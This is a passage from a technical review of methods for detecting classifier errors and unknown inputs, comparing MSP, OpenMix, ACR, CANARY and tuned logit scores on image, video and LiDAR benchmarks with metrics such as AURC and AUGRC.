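The Kinetics-600 test set, with about 700 errors among 3,800 clips, would be large enough for a first attempt. Half of the clips could supply real errors for training, and the other half could be used for testing. One network would train on the real errors, another on the same number of swapped clips, and a third on unaltered clips, all with the same mixture of soft labels. If the unaltered clips worked as well as the swapped ones, the benefit of MFS would come from its labels and not from any resemblance to real errors.

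## Independent evaluations and stronger post-hoc detectors

Most of the results so far come from people testing their own methods. Even Yan and Weng, who reran OpenMix, were proposing a rival method. Researchers with no stake in synthetic failures have run larger comparisons, but these cover other training methods, not OpenMix, RegMixup or ACR. They still show how hard MSP is to beat and how much a better post-hoc score can improve error detection without retraining.

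### Trained scores against MSP on six datasets

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested confidence scores from four research communities that had rarely compared their methods with each other's. The table gives AURC (times 1,000) on ordinary test images, using fairly small convolutional networks:

| Score | Wildlife cameras | ImageNet groups | Tissue slides | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
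|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| MSP with dropout | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Separate confidence output | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |
| DeepGamblers, own score | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| DeepGamblers, MSP with dropout | 54.8 | 7.05 | 4.30 | 66.3 | 5.29 | 4.63 |

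MSP with dropout averages 50 predictions, each made with a random part of the network switched off. The separate confidence output is the 2018 method that trains a network to give a confidence value alongside each prediction. DeepGamblers trains a reject class without synthetic failures.

ConfidNet halved MSP's AURC on the tissue slides but more than doubled it on the wildlife photographs. The other two trained scores were just as uneven. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their baseline includes the dropout version, which beat plain MSP on all six datasets but needs 50 passes through the network per prediction. The trained scores had no advantage on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs either, where plain MSP had an AURC of 289, ConfidNet 290 and the separate confidence output 327.

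Jaeger and colleagues also point out that retraining changes which predictions are wrong, so each trained method has its own set of errors to detect. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.85. A new training method then makes it get five of those 80 wrong, picked at random, and gives them the lowest confidence of all. Those five are easy to detect, so AUROC rises to about 0.88, although none of the original 20 errors has become easier to detect.

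They therefore recommend AURC, which also counts the newly incorrect predictions. On both CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than MSP with dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave the lower (better) AURC. AURC is thus sensible for choosing between whole systems, but less useful for telling whether a training method improved the confidence scores.

MSP can also look worse than it is because of rounding. Software usually stores numbers in 32 bits, which rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, logit leads of 18 and 25 both give a confidence of 1, which erases the ranking between them. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC from 85.9 to 94.9, a larger gain than OpenMix or ACR made in any of the tests above. With convolutional networks, the kind Zhu and colleagues used, the difference was at most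 0.06 points, so rounding probably doesn't explain OpenMix's gains.

### A better classifier or a better detector?

The DeepGamblers results suggest that its training helped in a way its designers didn't intend. With dropout in both cases, MSP had a lower AURC on a DeepGamblers network than on an ordinary one on four of the six datasets. But the confidence score that DeepGamblers trains specifically for rejection did worse than MSP on five of the six. (MSP had the benefit of 50 passes here, so the comparison is not quite fair.)

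*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) describes a similar finding by Feng and colleagues, who trained networks with some of the leading methods for teaching a classifier to abstain. They got better results by discarding the special confidence output and using MSP instead.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes one such method, Self-Adaptive Training. The method trains on the true labels for a set number of epochs, then mixes the network's own predictions into the labels. Images that are hard for the network to classify end up with less weight on their true class, which marks them as candidates for abstention. If MSP works better than the abstention output after this training, the training has mainly produced a better classifier.

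*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. Most of the apparent benefit of training them to abstain came from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

OpenMix and ACR already take their confidence from the most likely known class, so they have no special score to discard. Researchers could still run a similar check by scoring a finished OpenMix network with and without the reject logit in the softmax. If the two scores ranked errors equally well, the reject class would matter only during training, by improving the classifier. If removing the logit made the ranking worse, the logit would be helping to flag doubtful inputs. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this test, though it needs no retraining.

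### AUGRC and the share of silent failures

The error rate among accepted predictions is the right figure to quote to a patient whose result the system has accepted. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging this rate over all thresholds, as AURC does, gives a poor measure of the whole system. The paper instead divides the number of errors among accepted predictions by the total number of predictions, accepted or rejected, and averages the result over all levels of coverage. This average is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve.

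In the list of ten predictions from the first section, the errors were at ranks 5 and 10. The generalised risk is 0 for the first four levels of coverage, 0.1 for the next five and 0.2 for the last, so AUGRC is 0.7/10 = 0.07. If the classifier gets the tenth prediction right and nothing else changes, AUGRC improves to 0.06, whereas E-AURC got worse with the same change.

AUGRC also puts less weight on the most confident errors. In a list of 10,000 predictions ranked by confidence, an error at the top counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them. Small differences in AURC are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

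For a large test set with error rate r, AUGRC has a simple formula. Draw two predictions at random and use the confidence of one as the threshold for the other. AUGRC is the chance that the other prediction is wrong and still gets through. If the threshold comes from a correct prediction, an error gets through with probability 1 − AUROC. If it comes from another error, the chance is one half. So

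AUGRC ≈ r(1 − r)(1 − AUROC) + r²/2

In the example of the five spoiled predictions, AUGRC rises from 0.044 to 0.054, which correctly shows that the system got worse.

The formula also gives a cleaner way to separate accuracy from ranking in the earlier benchmarks. In this table (AUGRC times 1,000), the accuracy column changes only the error rate and keeps the ordinary network's AUROC. The ranking column gives the rest of the change:

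| Method and test | AUGRC, ordinary → new | Due to accuracy | Due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMix, CIFAR-100, ResNet110 (Zhu and colleagues) | 65.2 → 55.4 | −8.1 | −1.7 |
| OpenMix, CIFAR-10, wide residual (Yan and Weng) | 2.7 → 1.7 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| ACR, HMDB51 | 23.5 → 17.0 | −2.3 | −4.2 |
| ACR, Kinetics-600 | 37.0 → 33.8 | −0.6 | −2.6 |

The split roughly agrees with the earlier estimates from AURC. Accuracy accounted for the larger part only on CIFAR-100, so synthetic failures can do more than improve the classifier's accuracy.

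AUROC averages over thresholds, so the score with the higher AUROC can still be the worse choice for a system that uses one particular threshold. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, compared two scores for rejecting badly segmented regions of street scenes. The score with the higher AUROC (0.8420 against 0.8375) had a slightly higher failure rate among the 90% of regions it kept (24.71% against 24.46%). They computed AUROC over regions pooled from all images, but selected regions within each image.

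### Repairing MSP after training

Some very accurate networks are bad at ranking their own errors. With EfficientNet-V2-XL, an ImageNet classifier, the error rate among accepted predictions stayed above 5% however many predictions MSP rejected. Cattelan and Silva tested whether a different formula could repair such networks without retraining. Their best one works as follows:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
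2. Divide the results by their p-norm, (Σ |zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).
3. Use the largest of the resulting numbers as the confidence.
4. Choose the p that gives the lowest AURC on held-out labelled images, and go back to MSP if no value of p beats it.

With p = 2, this is the logit normalisation that Xia and colleagues used on smoothed networks. A larger p reduces the influence of unlikely classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, a top logit of 10, one serious rival, and 998 other logits that are all close to +1 or −1:

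| Rival's logit | Size of the other logits | Confidence, p = 2 | Confidence, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.293 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.254 | 0.993 |

A small change in the 998 unlikely classes matters more than a much stronger rival class at p = 2, but the rival class matters most at p = 5. The latter is better for judging whether the network picked the right class.

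Cattelan and Silva tried this on 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They measured normalised AURC, which is E-AURC divided by the E-AURC of random confidence scores, so 0 is perfect and 1 is random. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalised AURC fell from 0.44 to 0.17, and the network could then accept 55% of images at a 2% error rate. Even using the gap between the two largest logits as the confidence score, which needs no tuning, lowered it to 0.19.

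The repair helped 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, MSP was already about as good as any formula tested. One of these was VGG16, an older and less accurate network, on which the p-norm score did worse than MSP. MSP is the best possible score if the softmax probabilities are exactly right, so there is little to repair in a network whose probabilities are already good.

Near-optimal tuning took fewer than 500 labelled images on ImageNet and fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. The tuned score also carried over to moderately corrupted images. For a ResNet-50 at the second of five corruption levels, it could accept 58.6% of images at the network's original accuracy, compared with 52.3% for MSP.

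After tuning, differences in AURC among the 84 networks followed their accuracy almost perfectly. If the same were true of networks trained on synthetic failures, that training would improve tuned AURC only by improving accuracy. Researchers could check this by adding OpenMix networks to the same graph of AURC against accuracy and seeing whether they have lower AURC than other networks with the same accuracy.

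Cattelan and Silva found that the repairable networks tended to be underconfident. They suspect the cause is training techniques that create soft labels, such as label smoothing and Mixup. Li and colleagues saw a related problem with CutMix, which made a CIFAR-100 network slightly more accurate but raised its AURC with MSP.

OpenMix, RegMixup and ACR all use soft labels, so a tuned score might improve their networks too. But many of the ordinary networks in their benchmarks were trained on hard labels, and tuning may help these little, as Xia and colleagues found for their own ordinary networks. In that case, tuning the baseline would not remove the three methods' gains in ranking. However, in Yan and Weng's experiments, tuned ODIN roughly matched OpenMix's AURC on one CIFAR-100 network, which is the only direct hint that tuning could remove those gains.

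### How CANARY works

A formula based on logits can't use information that the final layer has discarded. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) use the embedding instead, which has 768 numbers in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. MSP reduces these to a single number. Small changes to the embedding affect MSP along one direction and leave it almost unchanged along the other 767.

Their detector, CANARY, needs no retraining. To prepare it for a finished classifier:

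1. Run the training images through the classifier and keep the embeddings of those it gets right.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which these embeddings vary most.
3. Subtract the mean embedding and remove the part along those 512 directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
4. Store the residuals, grouped by class.

Each new image then goes through these steps:

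1. The classifier predicts a class, say "dog", and CANARY computes the residual of the image's embedding.
2. CANARY measures the distance from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored dogs. A blurry cat that the classifier calls a dog may lie unusually far from correctly classified dogs, even if its MSP is high.
3. It converts the distance to a percentile, s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. It converts MSP to a percentile, s_m, in the same way, so that high values mean "typical of a correct prediction" for both.
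4. It combines the two as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. Shin and Kim choose the weight w on clean validation images and then keep it fixed.

Suppose two images both have an MSP percentile of 0.60, so MSP alone can't separate them, but their residual percentiles are 0.50 and 0.02. With w = 0.8, their combined scores, converted back from logarithms, are 0.58 and 0.30. With w = 0.95, they are 0.59 and 0.51, so the unusual residual has much less effect.

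Shin and Kim explain the third preparation step by arguing that the main directions separate the classes, which MSP already measures. To support this, they compared distances within the predicted class with distances to the whole training set. Using the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP, which already contained most of the distance's information about the class.

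However, Shin and Kim's own tests suggest that removing the main directions isn't essential. Across the five main networks, AUROC varied by at most 0.2 points as they increased the share of directions removed from 0% to 90%. They explain this by saying that the combination with MSP makes the extra class information harmless. The residual would then mainly save storage and computation, since comparing an image with its neighbours in the full embedding would work about as well.

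### How much CANARY gains

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other post-hoc scores on five ImageNet networks. They tested each network under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, natural photographs that are hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A), and paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R). CANARY equalled or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition on E-AURC and in 379 on AUROC, and its largest loss was 0.02 points of AUROC.

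The count says little about the size of the gains. The arrows in this table run from MSP to CANARY and give averages over the 77 conditions:

| Network | MSP's AUROC on clean images | Weight w on MSP | AUROC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 | 0.95 | 85.37 → 85.45 | 58.2 → 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6 | 0.95 | 83.89 → 84.01 | 82.3 → 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 | 0.80 | 85.31 → 85.76 | 61.4 → 56.9 |
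| Swin-B | 86.1 | 0.80 | 82.98 → 83.77 | 74.2 → 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8 | 0.70 | 83.18 → 84.06 | 87.5 → 78.0 |

On the two networks with the best MSP, CANARY's score is nearly the same as MSP, which explains why the gains are tiny and there are no losses. The 385 results are also less independent than they look, because 375 come from corrupted copies of the same ImageNet photographs. Gains were often larger on natural changes. On ImageNet-R, for example, AUROC rose from 81.3 to 84.1 for EfficientNet-B4 and from 82.0 to 83.9 for Swin-B.

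In the table, the better MSP is on clean images, the less CANARY adds. Shin and Kim call this pattern the headroom law and checked it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in fine-tuning. CANARY raised AUROC by 0.08 points for the version with the better MSP and by 0.42 points for the other. One pair of networks can't establish a law, but the trend is useful because an engineer can measure MSP on clean images before deciding whether to add CANARY.

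A simpler fix might also work on the networks where CANARY gains most. Cattelan and Silva's tuned logit score is not among the 19 methods compared with CANARY, so part of CANARY's advantage over MSP may be achievable from the logits alone. Another post-hoc score, fDBD, which is based on the distance to the decision boundary, outperformed CANARY on corrupted CIFAR-100 images for both networks, with an AUROC of 80.1 against 79.6 on one and 80.0 against 78.8 on the other.

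Shin and Kim cite OpenMix but don't compare CANARY with it, and they don't apply CANARY to a network trained on synthetic failures. CANARY can be used on such a network because it works on any trained classifier with an embedding. If the headroom law holds there too and OpenMix has improved MSP, CANARY should add less to an OpenMix network than to an ordinary one.

CANARY can't catch an error whose embedding is typical of the wrong class. If the embedding of a cat image lies among those of correctly classified dogs in every direction, both of CANARY's scores will be high. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation, and no choice of w removes it.

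### What each approach costs

The post-hoc detectors and the training methods need different things from the person deploying the system:

| Method | Retraining | Data needed beyond the training set | Extra cost per prediction | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | none | none | no |
| Tuned logit score | no | a few hundred labelled images | almost none | no |
| CANARY | no | labelled validation images | about 50 microseconds | no |
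| RegMixup | yes | none | none | yes |
| OpenMix | yes | many photographs of other classes | almost none | yes |
| ACR | yes | none | almost none | yes |

OpenMix and RegMixup roughly double the computation in each training step, because the network processes a batch of blended images as well as the ordinary ones. CANARY must store about 0.6 GB of reference data for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Shin and Kim measured CANARY's time of 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, and processing images in batches cut this to under 2 microseconds per image.

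The choice of detector may depend on access to the model. Someone who uses a classifier through another company's service can't retrain it, and usually can't read its embeddings or obtain its training images, which rules out CANARY as well. Cattelan and Silva's score still works if the service returns the probabilities for all classes, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which subtracting the mean removes.

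A post-hoc detector also leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. A hospital that has already validated a classifier can add a new confidence score, test it, and remove it if it performs poorly. Retraining creates a new classifier with different mistakes, so the hospital would have to validate the whole system again. In Yan and Weng's tests, OpenMix lowered accuracy on three of five networks and raised it on two. The evidence for post-hoc repair is also broader. It covers 84 networks in one study and hundreds of test conditions in the other, whereas OpenMix was tested on a handful of networks and ACR on test sets with as few as 33 errors.

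Retraining, however, can correct wrong predictions, while a detector can only reject them. In Zhu and colleagues' best case, OpenMix removed 125 of about 409 errors before any threshold was applied. Someone who is about to train a classifier anyway can get this benefit with some extra computing time during training and almost none when the system is in use.

Training can also change the embedding itself. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) starts from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to define an ideal detector. For any share of correct predictions that a system is willing to reject, it catches the most errors by ranking inputs according to the ratio

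(likelihood among correct predictions) / (likelihood among wrong predictions)

If a misclassified cat and a real dog have the same embedding, the ratio is the same for both, and no post-hoc score computed from that embedding can separate them. Training on synthetic failures might give the cat a different embedding. The ratio also requires a model of wrong predictions, which CANARY lacks because it stores only correct ones.

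For an existing classifier, it makes sense to try a tuned logit score first, then CANARY if the embeddings and training images are available. Retraining with synthetic failures is easier to justify for a new classifier, or when accuracy also needs to improve.

### A fair comparison at equal accuracy

None of these studies compares a tuned post-hoc detector with a network of equal accuracy trained on synthetic failures. The benchmarks for OpenMix and ACR compare them mostly with untuned scores on ordinary networks, and the studies of post-hoc detectors leave out synthetic failures. A basic version of this comparison would need only an ordinary network and an OpenMix network, each scored with MSP, the tuned logit score and CANARY. It would show whether tuning the score lets the ordinary network detect its errors as well as the OpenMix network does, and whether tuning also improves error detection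 in the OpenMix network.

Yan and Weng's wide residual network on CIFAR-10 would be a good place to start, since OpenMix improved ranking most clearly there. But their ordinary network had an AUROC of only 89.8, compared with 93.1 for the less accurate ordinary network in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so a tuned score may be able to repair its confidence.

Researchers could match accuracy by saving both networks at several points in training and choosing versions with the same error rate, but those versions would still make different errors. A stricter test would keep the ordinary network's predictions and score each one by the probability that the OpenMix network gives to the predicted class. Both detectors would then be tested on the same errors. Scores from a second network can help even without synthetic failures, so a second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, should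 score the same predictions as a control.

The test set would also have to be large. With an AUROC near 0.88 and about 2,400 errors, as on CIFAR-100, the 95% margin of error for the difference in AUROC between two networks is roughly 1.3 points by a standard approximation, if their errors are independent. Many of the gains in this literature are smaller than that. The ImageNet validation set, with around 10,000 errors for a typical network, would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points. Scoring the same predictions with both detectors would usually reduce it further.

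## Tests with corrupted inputs and unknown classes

Most of the tests so far used clean images and clips from the known classes. A deployed classifier also receives damaged inputs, such as blurred photographs, and inputs from classes it never learned. It can still label a damaged input correctly, so the task is still to find the wrong predictions, but every prediction on an input from an unknown class is wrong.

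### OpenMix on corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain copies of the CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on clean images and tested them on these copies. At the highest severity, OpenMix raised a ResNet110's average AUROC on CIFAR-10-C from 73.3 to 80.4. The table averages over all five levels, and the arrows run from MSP on an ordinary network to OpenMix:

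| Network | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet110 | 72.3 → 82.0 | 154.6 → 65.5 | 79.9 → 85.0 | 70.2 → 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, wide residual | 75.6 → 88.3 | 120.4 → 27.8 | 83.3 → 90.4 | 64.5 → 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, DenseNet | 71.1 → 81.4 | 154.7 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 85.6 | 68.6 → 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet110 | 45.3 → 50.6 | 356.9 → 303.8 | 77.4 → 78.6 | 76.7 → 74.6 |
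| CIFAR-100-C, wide residual | 51.4 → 62.1 | 299.8 → 176.2 | 79.7 → 84.1 | 72.8 → 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, DenseNet | 44.9 → 51.3 | 376.4 → 299.7 | 75.9 → 79.0 | 76.9 → 74.5 |

These gains are much larger than on clean images. With the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, OpenMix added 1.7 points of AUROC on clean images and 7 on corrupted ones. But the gain in accuracy grew more, from 1.3 points on clean images to 12.8 on corrupted ones. Applying the AUGRC formula to these averages suggests that higher accuracy accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of the improvement on all six networks. OpenMix mainly makes the classifier better at recognising objects in corrupted images, perhaps because the blended images it trains on, such as a cat mixed with a teapot, are also a kind of corrupted image.

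The correctness ranking loss, which needs no auxiliary photographs, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10-C by a third to a half as much as OpenMix did and barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C with ResNet110, its AUROC was 79.0, slightly higher than OpenMix's.

The combined effect is large for a user. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, about 18% of the ordinary wide residual network's accepted predictions on CIFAR-10-C are wrong, compared with about 6% for OpenMix. On clean images, both figures are near 1%. The measure favors both networks because its threshold is set using the corrupted images, whereas an engineer would normally have to choose it beforehand using clean ones.

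Class frequencies can also differ between training and use. Zhu and colleagues trained on versions of CIFAR in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. When they added OpenMix to an existing method for unbalanced data, AURC on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.1 to 38.1 and AUROC rose from 84.5 to 87.2. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 83.6%, which again explains most of the improvement.

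### ACR with a damaged video

Liu and colleagues tested ACR on HAC after damaging the video at the highest severity. They used blur, frost, changed brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, and left the optical flow untouched. ACR had a lower AURC than the other methods in most of these tests.

This set-up suits ACR because damaged video paired with clean optical flow is close to the conflict that MFS is meant to imitate. It is also somewhat artificial. Software computes optical flow from the video frames, so frost on a real lens would spoil both. Independent damage is more realistic for a camera and a LiDAR sensor, or for video and sound. HAC also has only 218 test clips, so a few errors could change the ranking of the methods.

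### Outlier exposure is far better at finding unknown classes

Outlier exposure made networks worse at detecting their own errors, but it does very well at detecting unknown classes, the task it was designed for. Zhu and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on six sets of unfamiliar images, including textures, house numbers and scenes. In the table, the middle column gives the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. The last column gives the usual FPR95 for errors on known classes. "Optimisation only" means sharpness-aware minimisation with weight averaging, and LogitNorm is a training method that fixes the length of the logit vector.

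| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | Unknown images accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 40.8% | 30.2% |
| Energy | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| LogitNorm | 13.0% | 46.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 38.8% |
| Optimisation only | 26.8% | 25.2% |
| OpenMix | 16.9% | 22.1% |

Energy, LogitNorm and outlier exposure detect unknown images better than MSP but detect errors worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse error detection of LogitNorm and outlier exposure to embeddings that cluster too tightly. OpenMix and better optimisation improve both kinds of detection, so the trade-off is avoidable. However, OpenMix accepts nearly five times as many unknown images as outlier exposure in the table. The ratio was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the same network accepted 77.5% of unknown images with MSP, 68.9% with OpenMix and 49.0% with outlier exposure.

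Which method is safer depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose the outlier exposure network makes as many errors as the ordinary one, about 409 in 10,000 known images. It then accepts about 159 of those errors, while OpenMix accepts 63. But OpenMix is 13 percentage points more likely than outlier exposure to accept an unknown image, so it is safer only when there are fewer than roughly 700 unknown images per 10,000 known ones.

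OpenMix's advantage over post-hoc scores is also less clear on unknown classes. With ResNet110, the energy score on the ordinary network accepted 34.0% of unknown images and OpenMix accepted 39.7%, although OpenMix had the higher AUROC. The pattern was the same with DenseNet. Zhu and colleagues suggest applying energy or ODIN to an OpenMix network, which might combine the gains of both.

### Unknown actions

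The MultiOOD benchmark trains a classifier on one set of action clips and treats clips from other datasets as unknown. Liu and colleagues used it to test Feature Mixing, and the ACR paper ran the same test with HMDB51 as the known dataset. The table gives averages over four unknown datasets, with energy as the score:

| Training | HMDB51 known, FPR95 | HMDB51 known, AUROC | Kinetics-600 known, FPR95 | Kinetics-600 known, AUROC |
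|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.7 | 92.6 | 62.0 | 75.1 |
| Mixup on embeddings | 24.7 | 94.0 | 57.7 | 76.1 |
| NP-Mix | 22.7 | 93.9 | 55.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature Mixing | 20.0 | 94.2 | 54.8 | 79.2 |
| ACR | 18.0 | 94.8 | not tested | not tested |

FPR95 seems to be defined in reverse here, as the share of known clips rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unknown ones. The HMDB51 percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 877, the number of known test clips, whichever dataset supplies the unknown clips. At that threshold, an ordinary network rejects 30% of known clips and ACR rejects 18%.

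Part of the gain comes from A2D, the method that pushes the modalities' predictions apart, rather than from the synthetic outliers. The NP-Mix figures for HMDB51 are identical to those in the ACR paper for NP-Mix combined with A2D, and the other outlier methods in the Feature Mixing comparison probably include A2D too. Feature Mixing beats NP-Mix by 2.7 points on HMDB51 but only 0.6 on Kinetics-600, so its main advantage is speed. It also did worse than ordinary training on one dataset of unknown classes, EPIC-Kitchens, where FPR95 rose from 8.1 to 10.2.

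ACR's result is more surprising, since its designers built it to find errors on known classes. It beat Feature Mixing on HMDB51 without the loss of error detection that outlier exposure causes. With MSP as the score, FPR95 was 35.8 for the ordinary network and 24.2 for ACR. Switching the ordinary network's score to energy lowered FPR95 to 29.7, about half of ACR's improvement, without retraining.

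Liu and colleagues also mixed HAC clips into the HMDB51 test set and measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from errors and unknown clips combined. ACR raised AUROC from 94.1 to 96.8 and cut the share of bad predictions accepted from 39.4% to 20.5%. The next-best method, Mixup, accepted 24.9%. ACR's AUROC is higher here than the 92.0 it reached on errors alone because unknown clips are easier to spot. The comparison used MSP throughout, so it doesn't show how well the ordinary network would have done with energy scores.

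### Unknown objects in street scenes

In the segmentation tests, Feature Mixing has to label each LiDAR point in a street scene as a known class or as unknown. The table gives FPR95, with MaxLogit as the score:

| Training | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | CARLA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.43 | 47.55 | 98.83 |
| A2D | 49.02 | 44.27 | 97.98 |
| Mixup on embeddings | 52.04 | 42.94 | 99.23 |
| NP-Mix | 48.57 | 41.69 | 41.81 |
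| Feature Mixing | 38.10 | 40.48 | 25.85 |
| Feature Mixing with A2D | 31.76 | 32.92 | 25.95 |

SemanticKITTI and nuScenes contain real recordings. Liu and colleagues treated all vehicles in them as unknown, removing the vehicles' labels from training but leaving the vehicles in the scenes. They warn that the network may learn what these supposedly unseen objects look like, and that cars and buses are poor examples of unexpected objects.

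They created CARLA-OOD to avoid both problems. It has 245 scenes from a driving simulator, with 34 kinds of unfamiliar object placed in front of the car in six kinds of weather. They trained the network on 6,000 simulated frames without these objects. The ordinary network had an FPR95 of 98.83, which is worse than the 95 expected from random scores. Feature Mixing lowered FPR95 to 25.85 and raised AUROC from 57.2 to 93.0.

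A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. A scene contains thousands of points, and results for points on the same object tend to be correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to 245 than to the number of points. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 20.6% to only 33.4%. Unknown points are rare, so even a good detector raises many false alarms.

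Training mattered more than the choice of score here. On SemanticKITTI, the network trained with both Feature Mixing and A2D had an FPR95 between 31.8 and 33.0 with all five scores that Liu and colleagues tried, including MSP. When they instead treated the ground classes as unknown, adding Feature Mixing to A2D still helped, lowering FPR95 from 71.2 to 36.3.

### Scoring errors and unknown inputs together

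To choose between a network that finds errors and one that finds unknown classes, a user needs a single measure that covers both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, by Li and colleagues, uses one threshold for unknown inputs and another for errors, and summarises this system in two ways, where DS stands for "double scoring".

**DS-F1** rewards a system for accepting many correct predictions and few bad ones. For any pair of thresholds, it is

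2 × correct predictions accepted / (all predictions accepted + all known inputs)

and the final score is the highest value over all pairs. Suppose a test set has 100 known and 50 unknown images, and the classifier gets 80 of the known ones right. With one threshold, it accepts 70 correct predictions, 8 errors and 15 unknown images, which gives 140/193 = 0.725. If a second threshold removes 10 of the unknown images at the cost of 2 correct predictions, the value rises to 136/181 = 0.751.

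**DS-AURC** extends the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of known inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are errors or come from unknown inputs. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages those risks.

Both measures still rise with the classifier's accuracy. In the example, even a perfect detector could reach only 160/180 = 0.889, because it can't accept more than 80 correct predictions. Both measures also depend on how many unknown inputs the test set contains.

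If someone picks the thresholds using the test answers, adding a second threshold can never worsen either measure, because it can be set so low that it rejects nothing. Without those answers, it can, so Li and colleagues ran a more realistic check with a CIFAR-100 network, MSP and ReAct, an OOD score that first clips unusually large features. They chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown images, then tested with handwritten digits. DS-F1 (times 100) was 26.0 with both thresholds, about one point higher than with ReAct alone (24.9), and 24.4 with MSP alone. The best possible pair for the digits would have given 31.9, so choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of unknown image lowered the score by nearly six points.

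### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

A second score helps most when unknown images look nothing like the training data. Li and colleagues combined MSP with each of 18 other scores on ordinary networks. "Near" unknown images resemble the known classes, as CIFAR-10 photographs resemble CIFAR-100 ones, and "far" images include digits and textures. The table gives the DS-AURC of the best combination:

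| Known classes | Unknown images | MSP alone | With best second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet | near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet | far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |

Picking the best of 18 after the fact inflates all four results, so the real benefit on near images may be close to zero. Near images are also the unknown inputs that most resemble a classifier's ordinary errors. For example, an unfamiliar breed of dog and a blurry cat are both harder to reject than a house number, for much the same reason.

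Li and colleagues use CutMix to illustrate the conflict between the two tasks. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, CutMix improved the detection of handwritten digits but worsened AURC on the known classes. Ordinary training scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC. This example uses KLM, a score that compares the output probabilities with the typical output for each class. But with MSP and the full set of unknown images, CutMix was worse than ordinary training at both tasks.

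SURE gives a clearer case, and the conflict runs the other way. The table shows CIFAR-100 results with MSP. The AUROC columns measure the separation of known from unknown images:

| Training | Accuracy | AURC on known classes | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| CutMix | 77.8 | 68.7 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| RegMixup | 79.4 | 51.7 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| SURE | 80.6 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
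| SURE+ | 81.7 | 39.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

SURE greatly lowered AURC on known classes, but its AUROC fell by five points on images far from those classes. RegMixup, one of its components, lost nearly three points. Tuning a method to detect errors can therefore make it worse at detecting unknown classes, while outlier exposure helps detect unknown classes but makes error detection worse.

### What SURE+ changes

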